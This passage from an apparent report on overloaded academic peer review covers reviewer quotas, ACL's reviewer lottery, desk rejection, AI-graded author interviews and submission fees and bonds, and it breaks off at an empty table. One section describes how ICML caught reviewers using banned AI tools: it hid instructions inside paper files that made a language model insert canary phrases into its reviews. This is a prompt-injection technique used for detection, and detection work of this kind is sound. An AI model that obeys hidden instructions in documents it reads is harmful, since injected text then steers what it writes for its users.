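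The new limit affects fewer papers than ICLR's 20%. Xing and Brian found that only 8.7% of the 2026 submissions had no author with a qualifying publication, and they think even this is an overestimate because their records miss some older papers. The other papers in ICLR's 20% apparently had authors who could have reviewed but were not on the final committee.

By ICLR's count, about 40% of the papers without a reviewer came from authors who had submitted more than one such paper. If the same share holds for Xing and Brian's smaller group, the limit would have affected about 3.5% of all submissions, and authors could have kept some of those. The limit would stop a newcomer from submitting dozens of papers, but it wouldn't reduce submissions from newcomers who each submit only one.

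Newcomers can also escape the limit by adding a qualified coauthor who did none of the work, a practice known as gift authorship. ICLR acknowledges that its rule encourages this, and asks people to report offers. The gain can be large. Suppose a newcomer has 20 papers ready, and the first of two authors gets two-thirds of the credit, as in the credit model behind Shah's quota. The newcomer could submit one paper alone for one unit of credit, or add a qualified coauthor to every paper and submit all 20 for about 13 units. Xing and Brian calculate that the newcomer gains from this arrangement unless the coauthor gets at least 95% of the credit.

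Lending a name can have very little downside for the qualified author. A researcher with three papers already owes six reviews, and appearing on 17 more doesn't increase that number. The main drawbacks are the risk to their reputation and having fewer places left for other papers under the cap of 20.

Xing and Brian argue that no quota can remove this incentive if it counts a joint paper for less than a solo one. But a strict quota can make it much weaker. Under Shah's harmonic rule with a budget of two, a two-author paper uses 0.7 of each author's budget. The newcomer could then submit two papers with a borrowed name and get 1.33 units of credit instead of one. The lender would have used 1.4 of their budget, leaving too little for a third such paper.

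Xing and Brian would instead let every team submit up to the cap. Qualified authors would have to review, but they wouldn't increase the number of papers their team could submit. This removes the incentive to add a qualified author just to submit more papers, but a newcomer could then submit 20 papers without supplying any reviewers.

### ACL's limit on the total

ACL Rolling Review tried several versions of a reviewing requirement before it decided to limit the total number of papers it reviews. From April 2024 it required one volunteer reviewer per paper. Some large laboratories volunteered the same senior author for all their papers, so they used far more reviewing than they supplied. ACL Rolling Review then asked prolific authors to review in proportion to their submissions, but the calculations became too complicated for them. In May 2025 it copied CVPR and required every qualified author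 to be available to review, which it expected to reduce the average reviewing load to about four papers.

A year later this was no longer enough. ACL Rolling Review's *An explanatory letter on the ARR May 2026 cycle* (2026) reports 17,087 submissions and 10,636 reviewers, up 62% and 23% since January. The editors assigned more reviews to authors with several papers and lowered the qualifications for reviewers, which they admitted might reduce the quality of reviews. They thought there were too many good-faith papers for the system to handle.

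ACL Rolling Review's *ACL sustainable reviewing policy* (2026), published that September, takes the supply of reviewers as fixed and fits the number of papers to it. It is the most complete of the current designs. It applies to submissions from October 2026, and it works as follows:

1. Each paper names a qualified "service contributor", who agrees to work as a reviewer or chair in that cycle. The contributor is usually an author, but can be someone else who knows the paper.
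2. The contributor vouches that the paper is ready for consideration at a leading conference.
3. One person can cover at most two papers, which means writing at most ten reviews. If more than two papers name the same person, a random draw decides which ones that person covers.
4. Papers with a contributor are guaranteed a review, unless they break some other rule. The rest enter a lottery for whatever reviewing capacity remains, and ACL Rolling Review rejects the losers without review.

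The current rules also require contributors to find a substitute in an emergency. If they don't, ACL Rolling Review rejects the papers they cover and any they coauthored. Contributors must also finish their reviews even if their own paper drops out, for example over a formatting error. Anyone who repeatedly vouches for worthless papers faces sanctions. The contributor therefore acts as a first judge who has read the paper and has something to lose by passing a bad one.

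The policy followed a cycle in which roughly 6,500 of about 17,000 submissions (38%) came from authors with no available publication record. ACL considered exempting one paper from each newcomer, as ICLR and CVPR do, but decided against it because most of these authors had submitted only one paper, so the rule would have exempted most of the papers.

Rough arithmetic suggests that the lottery need not exclude many people at first. A contributor who writes ten reviews to cover two papers supplies five per paper, and ACL Rolling Review's standard is three per paper, according to its changelog. If 62 of every 100 papers have a contributor, those contributors can supply up to 310 reviews, and all 100 papers need 300. The actual number will be lower because some contributors will serve as chairs and others may not write all ten.

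If the share of papers with a contributor fell to a third, the same arithmetic would give the other papers about a one in three chance of review. Under the older rules, the editors would have had to assign more reviews or recruit weaker reviewers. Under the lottery, the extra papers mostly reduce the odds for papers without a contributor, and the reviewers' load stays within its limit. The lottery therefore protects reviewers from growth in the number of authors, which neither a cap per author nor ICLR's limit on newcomers can do.

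The burden falls on newcomers with good papers and no connections, since a lottery treats their work the same as spam. Every extra paper is another entry, so people who submit in bulk reduce everyone else's chances. ACL's cap on submissions per author limits this somewhat. ACL is also broadening its qualifications and plans to match newcomers with mentors.

Contributors need not be authors, so newcomers don't have to offer authorship to recruit a contributor. But someone who agrees to write up to five reviews for a stranger's paper may still want something in return, and authorship is an obvious thing to offer. ACL Rolling Review was still implementing the lottery in October, so it is too early to say how many newcomers will find contributors.

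### Are conscripted reviews any good?

All these rules count reviews, but a review can be complete without being useful. The position paper *Want Better ML Reviews?* (2026) argues that requiring every eligible author to review is "a slow-acting poison", because the rule assumes that all of them are able and willing to review well. Its evidence comes mostly from the conferences' own rules. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence told its 2026 reviewers to do their best with papers outside their expertise. ACL Rolling Review made the duty universal, then only two months later began to excuse qualified authors who lacked the relevant knowledge.

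Reviewers can also save effort by giving the work to a language model. ICML 2026 divided its reviewers between a policy that banned such tools and one that allowed them for understanding papers and polishing reviews. No reviewer who strongly preferred to use AI was placed under the ban. The conference looked for violations by hiding instructions in each paper's file that a person would not see but a language model would read (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026, *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*). These told the model to include two phrases, drawn at random from a list of 170,000, in any review it wrote. A person then checked every review that contained the phrases.

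The test caught 795 reviews by 506 people who had agreed not to use AI. Of those people, 398 were reciprocal reviewers for papers still under consideration, and ICML rejected all 497 of those papers, about 2% of its submissions. Agarwal and colleagues don't say what share of all the reviewers under the ban were reciprocal reviewers, so these figures don't show that they break the ban more often than volunteers. ICML penalized them for breaking their agreement, and Agarwal and colleagues don't claim that the reviews were bad.

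The trick catches only reviewers who give the whole file to a model and copy out the answer. In an anonymous survey after the review process, reported by Dudík, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban said they had used a language model anyway. The survey excluded reviewers ICML had already caught. Among reviewers allowed limited use, 36.5% admitted to at least one use that their policy prohibited. Many who broke the rules mentioned their workload or uncertainty about what was allowed.

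ICML also ran a randomized experiment on the two policies. Of the 16,877 papers whose authors accepted either policy, it moved a random tenth to reviewers barred from using AI. It accepted 27.0% of those papers and 26.5% of the others, and their average scores were 3.31 and 3.32 out of 6, respectively. Reviews were about 7% longer where the conference allowed AI, and area chairs rated them very slightly higher. ICML also randomly assigned willing reviewers to one policy or the other, and the two groups gave the same papers almost the same scores.

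Because so many reviewers broke the rules, the experiment compares two policies more than it compares reviews with and without AI. The ban did have some effect, since in the second comparison AI-detection software classified 48% of reviews under the ban as human-written, compared with 35% under the looser policy. But the experiment did not test whether reviewers in either group noticed errors. Dudík cites an earlier experiment at another machine learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified a flaw that the organisers had inserted. If careful reading is already that rare, an AI tool could replace much of reviewers' reading without changing the scores.

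A sanction can also reward the behaviour it is meant to stop. In 2026, ICLR ran two AI detectors on every review and told area chairs which ones both had classified as entirely machine-written. Reviewers whom area chairs repeatedly reported for poor reviews will lose that role, which may be a relief to someone who was required to review and never wanted to. ACL's policy handles this better because a disqualified reviewer can no longer cover their own papers and must either find another contributor or enter the lottery.

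### Applicants who review each other

Astronomers had the same problem earlier. Observatories receive far more proposals than their telescopes have time for, and panels of experts used to read them all. In *Telescope time without tears*, Merrifield and Saari (2009) complained that some colleagues repeatedly avoided this work, or did it so badly the first time that nobody asked them again. Merrifield and Saari suggested that applicants review each other's proposals.

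In distributed peer review, someone who submits *m* proposals must review *n* × *m* of other people's. If *n* is ten, an applicant with three proposals writes 30 reviews. *Distributed peer review enhanced with natural language processing and machine learning* (2020) points out that this workload also discourages people from submitting too many proposals, and treats this as a practical limit on submissions. ICLR's reviewing duty lacks this deterrent because a fourth paper adds no reviews.

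*The Gemini Observatory Fast Turnaround Program* (2014) describes an early field trial, held in 2014. The organisers asked Canadian applicants to review each other's proposals, then compared the results with the regular committee's grades. The two rankings were somewhat correlated and agreed about the weakest proposals, but the applicants whose proposals the committee liked best did not take part. Some of those who declined said that ten proposals were too many to review, and others expected to get telescope time anyway. A voluntary trial like this can't show how a compulsory scheme would work. Gemini later used the system for a channel limited to 10% of its telescope time.

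The largest test is at ALMA, a radio observatory in Chile. After a pilot with 249 proposals, described in *Analysis of the ALMA Cycle 8 Distributed Peer Review Process* (2022), ALMA adopted distributed peer review for most proposals in 2021 and for nearly all of them a year later. Each applicant names a member of their team, who ranks ten other proposals from best to worst and comments on each. Every proposal receives ten reviews, so each team supplies as many reviews as it uses. If the reviewer doesn't finish, ALMA automatically rejects the team's own proposal.

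*Distributed Peer Review at ALMA* (Carpenter and Corvillón, 2026) compares distributed review with ALMA's earlier panels, using over 20,000 proposals and 160,000 reviews. In the last full year of panels, 158 people wrote 10,702 reviews, or about 68 each. In 2025, 1,106 people wrote 15,931, or about 14 each. The new system produced about 50% more reviews, and each reviewer wrote about a fifth as many.

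The rankings changed little overall. Proposals from Europe and North America, for example, did better than average under both systems, although East Asian proposals improved under the new one. Reviewers often disagreed about individual proposals, but so had panel members before they met, and discussion had only partly reduced their disagreement. ALMA began hiding applicants' names from reviewers at the same time, so this was not a controlled experiment. Different proposals might also have won under the two systems, even though the overall patterns were similar.

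The written comments were mostly adequate, with reviewers rating 10% of them as low quality in 2025. The ratings did not depend on the writer's career stage, which is encouraging for schemes that require graduate students to review. But ALMA has received a steady 1,600 to 1,700 or so proposals a year since it introduced the system, and its applicants come from research teams that know how to use a radio telescope. It has not had to handle thousands of applicants who cannot judge anyone else's work.

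Funding agencies have published less about their trials. The US National Institute of Food and Agriculture ran a pilot in 2016, some years after the National Science Foundation ran one, but did not publish its results. The UK government has applicants for its public AI computing resource review each other's applications. Its *distributed peer review applicant and reviewer guidance* forbids them to use generative AI to prepare reviews, but ICML's experience suggests this rule will be hard to enforce.

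### The temptation to mark rivals down

Applicants who review each other compete for the same telescope time, so they could gain by ranking good rivals low, but at ALMA the gain is very small. Each reviewer ranks ten of about 1,600 proposals, and ten reviewers rank each proposal. Moving a rival from fifth place to tenth therefore worsens its average rank by only half a place. It also moves five other proposals up one place each, because reviewers must rank all ten. Ranking a rival low helps only if the rival is just above the cut-off and the reviewer's own proposal is just below it.

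The temptation is much stronger in a small competition. If 20 people apply for five grants and each reviews ten proposals, everyone can influence about half of their rivals. To counter this, Merrifield and Saari suggested slightly raising the proposals of applicants whose rankings agreed closely with the overall result. A dishonest ranking would then lose an applicant this boost, but so would an honest minority opinion. Reviewers would therefore have a reason to guess what others will think, and unusual proposals might suffer.

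Machine learning conferences don't have a fixed number of places to award, so their reviewers have less reason to sabotage rivals. NeurIPS says space played a negligible role in its 2025 decisions. But reviewers may not believe this, because the acceptance rate stays close to 25% each year.

Helping a friend is easier than harming thousands of rivals, because one generous review can affect the friend's paper. NeurIPS was worried about fake reviewer accounts and groups of authors who arrange to review each other's papers, so it relied less on reviewers' requests for particular papers and more on automatic matching. The chairs say this probably made some reviews less reliable and added to their own work.

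## What does rejection without full review save, and what does it lose?

An editor can often reject a weak paper in minutes, while a full review takes hours of work from several people. Desk rejection therefore saves a lot of reviewing, but it also loses good papers. At one AI conference that measured its mistakes, a quick first filter removed nearly half of the submissions, including more than a fifth of the papers that reviewers would have accepted. A few venues have also begun to question authors to check whether they understand what they submitted.

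### Broken rules, weak papers and missing reviewers

The least controversial reason for desk rejection is that a paper breaks the venue's rules. Reiter, who helps edit the journal Transactions of the Association for Computational Linguistics (TACL), describes one such submission in *Desk rejection is an unfortunate necessity*. It was a 40-page Word document that was not about language processing. TACL also rejects papers that are slightly too long. Editors rarely get such decisions wrong, because anyone can check a page count.

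Editors also reject papers they think are too weak to succeed. A TACL editor looks at a paper for 10 to 15 minutes and rejects it if acceptance seems very unlikely, or if the editor still can't understand it. Another editor then checks the decision. In some months the journal desk-rejects two-thirds of its submissions, for this or other reasons. Reiter, who has had papers unfairly rejected this way, warns that radical or interdisciplinary papers, which may be more useful than incremental ones, are also more at risk.

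Leiter Reports' *Just to put journal submissions in perspective* (2022) describes a philosophy paper that an annual selection named among the ten best of the year. One leading journal had desk-rejected it and another had turned it down after asking for revisions before a third published it. So a mistaken desk rejection may only delay a good paper, but editors and reviewers at other journals then spend some of the time that the first journal saved.

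Some journals now refuse papers because they have nobody to review them. *Manuscript rejected for lack of reviewers* (Turner, 2026) reproduces a letter from a journal whose reviewing capacity had not kept up with a "dramatic increase" in submissions. The letter contained no criticism of the paper. Turner had reviewed 13 manuscripts for a single journal in the previous six months. Refusing papers this way takes almost no time, but editors who don't look at the papers first are as likely to reject a good one as a bad one. ACL Rolling Review's lottery has the same weakness, but authors can avoid the lottery by supplying a reviewer.

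### The arithmetic of a first filter

A filter based on merit saves time only if it removes enough papers. Suppose each paper would get three reviews of three hours each. If two editors spend 15 minutes each on every submission and reject two-thirds, they use half an hour per submission and save reviewers six hours on average. If they reject only 5%, they save reviewers an average of 27 minutes per submission, which is less than the 30 minutes the editors spend.

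To find out how many good papers a filter loses, a venue has to review some of the papers it would have rejected. *Lessons learned from Summary Reject phase* (Bessiere, 2021) describes how the 2020 International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence did this. Bessiere, who chaired the programme, asked 7 or 10 senior committee members to spend 5 to 10 minutes on each paper and vote on whether it deserved a full review. An area chair then decided, with or without reading the paper. The area chairs marked 2,268 of 4,734 papers for rejection, but Bessiere picked 100 of these at random and sent them for full review.

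| Senior members' vote | Area chair's decision | Papers | Fully reviewed | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review | Review | 2,442 | 2,442 | 582 (23.8%) |
| Review | Reject | 1,109 | 42 | 4 (9.5%) |
| Reject | Review | 24 | 24 | 1 (4.2%) |
| Reject | Reject | 1,159 | 58 | 4 (6.9%) |

The conference accepted 8 of the 100. At the same rate, it would have accepted about 173 of the other 2,168, although with such a small sample the true number could plausibly be anywhere from 75 to 330. It accepted 591 papers in all, so without the filter it might have accepted about 764. That means the filter rejected about 23% of the acceptable papers. The 8% error rate is much lower because it is a share of the papers the filter rejected, most of which were weak.

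In return, the conference avoided about 8,700 reviews, assuming each rejected paper would have had four. Voting took between 2,800 and 8,000 hours, depending on how many people voted on each paper and how long they spent. Leaving out the area chairs' time, the filter saved more time than it used as long as a full review took more than about an hour. But it saved ordinary reviewers' time by using that of senior members, who had 38 papers each on average.

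Reviewers also make mistakes in full review, so some of the lost papers may not have deserved acceptance. Bessiere read the reviews of the eight accepted papers and considered two to be real losses and four to be borderline or open to dispute. Reviewers seemed to have been too generous to the other two. Counting only the two real losses reduces the estimate from 173 papers to about 43. However, Bessiere designed the filter and had recommended rejecting one of the eight, so the judgement is not independent. NeurIPS made a similar point about full review after its 2021 consistency experiment, when it told authors that a rejection may reflect the process more than the paper.

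The senior members had voted to review both papers that Bessiere counted as real losses, but area chairs overruled them. Bessiere calculates that a rule based on votes alone could have kept both papers with only slightly more reviewing. This suggests several quick opinions are better than one, but two papers are very little evidence.

In their comments, the voters complained of a lack of novelty far more often than full reviewers did, and mentioned technical flaws much less often. A quick filter like this removes papers that look incremental, but an original-looking paper with a false step in the middle can easily pass.

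### From quick reading to AI-assisted triage

NeurIPS tried a similar filter the same year. Area chairs skimmed the papers and picked out those they thought had no chance, and more senior chairs checked their choices. According to Synced's *Google, Stanford, & MIT Top NeurIPS 2020 Accepted Papers List* (2020), of 9,467 full submissions, 184 were withdrawn or broke the rules, and the chairs desk-rejected about 11%. Submissions had grown by 38% in a year, so even after the desk rejections, reviewers had about a fifth more papers than the year before.

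Many authors were angry that they learned so little from the decision. Synced's *Poorly-Explained NeurIPS 2020 Desk-Rejects Peeve ML Researchers* (2020) describes a form on which area chairs ticked one-sentence reasons and could explain further only by selecting "other reasons". One professor said that students had asked what to do next because the notice didn't explain what had gone wrong. Reiter once felt that authors deserved feedback after months of work, but now thinks that editors owe none to people who submit machine-written papers or only want to improve their CVs. However, an editor who looks at a paper for ten minutes may not be able to tell these people from a student with a weak first paper.

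The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence filters papers more carefully, by reviewing them in two phases. It gets initial reviews for each paper, rejects the papers that do badly, and assigns more reviewers to the rest. If it rejects half the papers after two reviews and gives the others four in total, the average falls from four reviews per paper to three. This saves less reviewing time than rejecting papers after a ten-minute look, but the reviewers have read the paper and the authors get comments. In 2026 the conference also used an AI system to review each of 22,977 papers, which took less than a day in total.

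The Conference on Human Factors in Computing Systems (CHI) is going further by using AI in the filter itself. CHI 2026 received 6,730 submissions, 34% more than the year before, and accepted 1,702, according to its *Papers Chairs' Welcome*. To reduce the load, CHI 2026 (2025) added a step called "assisted desk reject" for papers "so far from acceptable as to make external reviews unnecessary". People provided the assistance in this step. One group of chairs flagged weak papers, and another read them in more depth and decided together whether to reject them.

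CHI 2027 says an automated tool will flag papers for possible desk rejection, and chairs will check those papers and decide. Cox, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Tools in the CHI 2027 Papers Review Process*, stress that humans remain responsible. The plan still surprised some researchers. Crichton (2026) understood it to mean that chairs would read AI-generated summaries to reject 40–50% of submissions. Echtler (2026) asked the organisers to disclose which model they were using and publish its instructions.

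If Crichton is right about the summaries, human responsibility may not protect authors much. A chair who reads only a summary cannot notice what the model left out, and checking the paper takes up the time the summary was supposed to save. CHI accepted a quarter of its papers in 2026, so in principle it could remove 45% without losing a good one. With the 8% error rate that Bessiere found, a conference of the same size would lose about 240 good papers. CHI could measure its own error rate by sending 100 randomly chosen rejected papers for full review. This would take a few hundred reviews, compared with the roughly ten thousand the filter would save.

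### Asking authors to explain their papers

Transactions on Machine Learning Research (TMLR), a volunteer-run journal, has tried testing authors on their own papers. Its desk rejections rose from about 6% of submissions in 2023 to about 53% in 2026, according to 机器之心's Chinese news report *AI代写论文露馅* (2026). In August 2026 Nihar Shah, one of the journal's editors-in-chief, picked ten papers that were heading for desk rejection and invited their authors to discuss them. According to TMLR's summary, most could not answer basic or technical questions about their work.

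Seven of the ten interviews took place. One author withdrew the paper, one was too busy and one did not turn up. Of the seven papers, three had authors who could not answer basic questions, such as what problem the paper addressed or what its symbols meant. All three were the work of a single author. Three other papers had authors who could explain the general idea but struggled with the technical details. The last author answered every question, but agreed that Shah had found a major error in one of the paper's main claims. TMLR rejected all ten papers, but invited this author to correct the paper or narrow its claims and resubmit.

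These results are weak evidence about TMLR's submissions in general, because Shah chose informally from papers that the journal already expected to reject. They do suggest that its editors were choosing sensibly. But the interviews saved no time, because Shah spent 20 to 25 hours on eight papers, about three hours each, which is as long as many full reviews take.

From January 2027, TMLR will therefore ask some authors to take an automated interview before full review, according to the journal's *Towards More Ambitious and Responsible Research* (2026). The system is called greCAPTCHA, after a graduate admissions test and the puzzles that websites use to keep out bots.

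In the prototype described in *greCAPTCHA* (Payan, Gyevnár and colleagues, 2026), an author uploads a paper and says which parts they contributed. A language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, then writes questions about those parts and grades the answers. The author may have to give the reason for a choice that the paper doesn't explain, say under what conditions the method would fail, define a concept that the paper takes for granted, or pick the correct version of a reported fact from several options.

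To test it, Payan and colleagues, who include Shah, recruited 31 researchers in Pittsburgh, most of them PhD students. Each took one test on a paper of their own and another on a paper they had not written, which the team had sent them the day before. Each test had eight questions and a 15-minute limit. About half got an unfamiliar paper in their own field, and the rest got one from a distant field.

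Participants averaged 49.7 out of 100 on their own papers and 27.2 on the unfamiliar ones. The AUC was 0.90, meaning that a randomly chosen own-paper score would be higher than a randomly chosen unfamiliar-paper score about 90% of the time. The multiple-choice questions hardly helped, since participants could search the paper for the answer, and leaving them out raised the AUC to 0.93.

Payan and colleagues put the lowest false-positive rate at around 20%, so the system would wrongly flag about one in five authors who understand their papers. If TMLR interviewed 100 authors, 30 of whom didn't understand their papers, the system might catch 27 of those 30. It would also flag 14 of the 70 who did understand, so about a third of the flagged authors would be flagged by mistake. Payan and colleagues say that a failed answer does not prove a lack of understanding and should not automatically count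 as a violation.

Most of the complaints were about grading. Sixteen participants disagreed with some of their grades, and one protested when the system rejected their account of something they had invented. Three said they had been asked about a coauthor's part of the work. Others worried that the test partly measured typing speed or fluency in English. Three people scored lower on their own papers than on unfamiliar ones. All three were junior researchers, and Payan and colleagues think they probably did have gaps in their knowledge.

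The experiment also leaves out the people the system is meant to catch. Participants had little reason to study a stranger's paper, whereas someone who submits an AI-written paper could spend days preparing. One participant asked an AI system to explain the unfamiliar paper and scored only 1.3. Another, who prepared for five minutes and knew the research area, scored 50.6, close to the 53.1 they got on their own work. Overall, scores inside and outside people's fields did not differ significantly, but with about 15 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference.

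Even an imperfect exam may discourage careless submissions. One participant said they would have to "really be invested" in a conference that required a half-hour test, and thought this might be good for conferences with too many submissions. In Bergstrom and Gross's model, the test raises the burden of submitting, especially for authors who would first have to learn what their papers say. Another participant objected that the test makes extra work for careful researchers and won't stop people who don't care.

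### Is a paper worth reading if its author can't explain it?

Understanding does not guarantee correct work and is not always needed to produce it. The best-informed author Shah interviewed had written a paper with a major error. *Let's Ask Students About Their Programs, Automatically* (2021) notes that students sometimes write working code they do not understand. In research mathematics, STOC 2027 says that AI tools now let people solve important open problems without understanding the problem, the area or the reasons for studying it.

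An author's failure to explain a paper is therefore weaker evidence against it than it used to be. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all papers are sound. When people did all their own research, perhaps 2% of authors with sound papers and 20% of those with unsound ones could not explain them. About one in eleven of the unexplained papers would be sound. If AI does much of the work and the figures rise to 30% and 60%, a third of the unexplained papers are sound. As AI gets better at research, a venue that rejects papers on this basis will lose more good work.

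The organisers of STOC and TMLR give other reasons for their tests. Each submission to STOC 2027 must come with a video in which at least one author explains the paper. STOC's organisers want the conference to be a useful place to meet, and they fear talks by people who cannot answer basic questions about their own results. The committee still judges mainly the paper. Reviewers may watch the video, particularly if they suspect that AI wrote the paper and the authors don't understand it. The video therefore need not take any of their time, but an author could read out an AI-written script, and nobody can ask a follow-up question.

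TMLR's reason is that authors should not take credit for work they can't take responsibility for. Shah adds that journals often recruit reviewers from among their authors, and someone who doesn't understand their own paper may not be able to judge anyone else's. These are good reasons to deny someone credit or a place on a committee, but they don't make the result less useful to readers. TMLR's *Acceptance Criteria* concern whether good evidence supports the claims, whether some readers would be interested and whether the writing is clear. An interview before full review could stop a paper that would have met all three.

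A better argument for the interview concerns the judge's attention. If an author can't check their own paper, the reviewer may be the first person to check it, and will get no useful answer from the author when a step is unclear. Such a paper takes longer to review even if it is correct, so a busy journal might put it behind others, as it might a badly written one.

This argument is weaker for a proof that a computer has checked line by line, because the reviewer doesn't have to verify the steps. Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the paper's claim and decide whether the result matters. A submitter who can't help with either leaves both tasks to the reviewer, but they take much less work than checking a long proof by hand.

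STOC's rules also limit what readers lose if the committee rejects such a paper. The conference will post every submission publicly, so other researchers can still find a correct proof and explain it better than its submitter could. Reviewers may use language models to help check correctness, as long as they make the final judgement themselves.

Questioning authors works best against people who have barely read what they submit. It would do little against an obfuscated argument, because its author might be able to explain every step without knowing which one is false.

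## Do fees and bonds deter bad arguments more than good ones?

A charge reduces the number of arguments people submit. It deters weak arguments more than strong ones only if the people making weak arguments expect to fail more often and have about as much to gain as everyone else. When British employment tribunals and US federal courts made claims more expensive, claims fell by more than 40%, but the remaining claims did not succeed more often. In theory, a bond should deter weak arguments more selectively than a fee, but it stops working when the judge can't tell false arguments from sound ones.

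### A hundred dollars a paper

The International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI) introduced a submission fee for its 2026 meeting, which it ran jointly with the European conference ECAI. IJCAI-ECAI 2026's *Primary Paper Initiative* (2025) set the fee at 100 US dollars per submission, waived if none of the paper's authors appeared on any other submission. An author with two papers therefore owed 200 dollars, because neither paper qualified for the waiver. A student whose only paper listed a professor with other submissions also owed the fee.

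The money supports reviewers through discounts on conference registration. Under IJCAI-ECAI 2026's *PPI Reviewer Benefits*, reviewers who did everything on time and took on extra papers could register free. Those who reliably delivered at least five reviews paid half price, and those who wrote three or four, or one or two at short notice, got a quarter off. Reviewers who couldn't travel to the conference got nothing. Early registration cost members 980 dollars, so one free place used up about ten fees. A thousand paying papers would therefore fund about 100 free places, but their first round of reviews would need 400 reviewers, at two reviews per paper and five per reviewer.

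IJCAI received 6,342 full submissions in 2026 and accepted 858, according to IJCAI-ECAI 2026's press page (2026). The listing site MyHuiban's *Conference Information* gives 5,651 submissions for 2024 and 5,404 for 2025, so the total rose by about 17% in the year the fee began. This is slow growth for the field, since ICLR's submissions grew by 68% in its 2026 cycle. At that rate, IJCAI would have received about 9,100 papers. The 2026 total also includes the journal and demonstration tracks, and probably some papers that would otherwise have gone to a separate ECAI, so the underlying growth may have been even slower.

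Besides charging the fee, IJCAI-ECAI 2026 limited each author to eight submissions and rejected papers that did badly in their first two reviews. Authors also had to declare whether another conference had rejected the paper in the past year and, if so, upload the rejected version with its reviews. The organisers promised to assess the fee's results. At the opening ceremony, the programme chair, Diego Calvanese, said that limiting submissions, partly through the fee, had helped maintain review quality, but he gave no figures.

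We also can't tell from these totals whether the missing papers were weak. If the fee had removed mostly bad papers, the acceptance rate might have risen, but IJCAI accepted 13.5% of submissions in 2026, compared with 19.3% in 2025 and 14% in 2024. The rate is a poor guide to quality, though, because a conference can change its standards or number of places each year.

Some authors may have avoided the fee while still submitting all their papers. *Want Better ML Reviews?* predicts that prolific authors will respond to strict caps by taking their names off papers, and IJCAI's waiver creates the same incentive. A professor can save a student 100 dollars by leaving their own name off the student's only paper, but reviewers still have to read it.

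### When a price separates weak papers from strong ones

Let *V* be how much more an author gains from acceptance at this venue than from the next best use of the paper, such as sending it somewhere less selective. As in Bergstrom and Gross's model, an author with a chance *p* of acceptance submits only if *pV* exceeds the cost, which here is a fee *F*. The fee keeps weak papers out and lets strong ones in when

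*p*(weak) × *V* < *F* < *p*(strong) × *V*

*Honest signaling in academic publishing* (Tiokhin, Panchanathan and colleagues, 2021) derives this condition from signalling theory, which economists and biologists use to explain how communication can stay honest when lying would benefit the liar. Everyone pays the same fee, but weak papers are less likely to succeed.

*Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (Arbuzov, Mosbacker and Bei, 2026) gives realistic estimates of the chance of acceptance, from a simulation of conference reviewing fitted to two experiments at NeurIPS. In the simulation, a paper from the bottom half of submissions has a 5% chance of acceptance, and one ranked between the top 10% and the top 25% has a 51% chance. A fee would separate these two groups if it lay between 5% and 51% of what acceptance is worth to the author. A fee of 100 dollars therefore works only if acceptance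 is worth between about 200 and 2,000 dollars. A paper at a leading conference can help someone get a job or a grant, so acceptance is probably worth more than 2,000 dollars to many authors, and they would pay to submit weak papers too.

A higher fee would deter more of them, but the range of useful fees depends on how well reviewers judge. If overwork made reviews so noisy that the two chances became 15% and 35%, the fee would have to lie between 0.15*V* and 0.35*V*. If reviewers couldn't tell the papers apart at all, no fee would separate them. A fee therefore sorts papers least well at venues where reviewers are most overloaded, although it could still relieve the overload by reducing the number of submissions.

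The condition also assumes that *V* is the same for everyone. Suppose one author values acceptance at 20,000 dollars and has a weak paper with a 5% chance of acceptance, for an expected gain of 1,000 dollars. Another values acceptance at 1,000 dollars and has a good paper with a 51% chance, for an expected gain of 510 dollars. A fee of 600 dollars would deter only the author with the good paper.

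Economics journals have long charged submission fees. *The Price of Submission* (Fourie, 2026) argues that these fees select the papers whose authors most value submitting. These are the best papers only if authors who value submitting more also tend to have better work.

### Fees and queues at economics journals

Fourie surveyed 500 highly ranked economics journals in July 2026 and found that 113 charged for submission. Of the top 50 journals, 34 charged a fee, compared with one of the last 50. The median fee was 143 dollars. Of the 66 journals that Fourie could match to a list from 2019, 23 had raised their fee and one had lowered it. This suggests that selective journals find fees useful, but we can't tell from a survey of prices which papers the fees keep away.

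A fee at one journal may also just send papers to another. If an author skips the top journal because of its fee and tries the second one instead, the field saves only the reports that the top journal's referees would have written, and saves none if its editor would have desk-rejected the paper. In Fourie's model, fees reduce the total demand for refereeing only when authors give up, try fewer journals, or switch to journals that ask for fewer reports. Some of the papers missing from IJCAI may likewise have gone to other conferences.

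The wait for a journal's decision also acts like a submission fee. Leslie (2005), in *Are delays in academic publishing necessary?*, points out that if submitting carried no delay or other serious burden, authors would do best to start with the most prestigious journal and work their way down. Azar (2005), in *The Review Process in Economics*, argues that this wait is the main burden of submitting a finished manuscript, and that faster decisions would attract many more weak papers.

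Fees are hardest on authors with little money, while delays are hardest on those in a hurry, such as a student about to apply for jobs. Cotton (2013), in *Submission Fees and Response Times in Academic Publishing*, finds that when authors differ in their ability to pay and to wait, a journal gets the best papers by combining moderate fees with moderate delays. This fits with Fourie's finding that a journal with a long wait needs a smaller fee to reduce its queue by the same amount.

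Delay probably deters authors less now that AI can help them write papers quickly. Journals require authors to submit a manuscript to one journal at a time, so a scholar who writes one paper a year loses a lot by waiting eight months for a rejection, much more than someone who can produce another paper tomorrow. Conferences can't easily use delay as a deterrent because they decide on all their papers by a fixed date.

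Azar, in *The Academic Review Process*, suggests making low-quality papers wait longer than good ones. This would target weak papers better than a uniform delay, but an editor would first have to identify them.

### When does a bond work?

Unlike a fee, a bond costs authors money only if their submission fails. Tiokhin and colleagues describe a similar loss that occurs without a bond. A rejected paper may lose value because another team publishes first or because the journal has posted its negative reviews. If an author would lose half as much from rejection as they would gain from acceptance, submitting is worthwhile only with at least a one in three chance of acceptance, even without a fee. Weak papers are rejected more often, so their authors can expect to lose more.

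To see when a deliberate bond works, let *G* be what someone gains if their argument stands, and *B* the bond they lose if the judge condemns it. The judge catches a false argument with probability *q* and wrongly condemns a sound one with probability *f*. Someone who knowingly submits a false argument expects (1 − *q*)*G* − *qB*, so they stay out if

*B* > *G*(1 − *q*)/*q*

Someone with a sound argument expects (1 − *f*)*G* − *fB*, so they take part if

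*B* < *G*(1 − *f*)/*f*

A bond can meet both conditions only if the judge condemns false arguments more often than sound ones (*q* > *f*). The table gives three examples.

| Chance of catching a false argument (*q*) | Chance of condemning a sound one (*f*) | Bond must exceed | Bond must be below |
|---|---|---|---|
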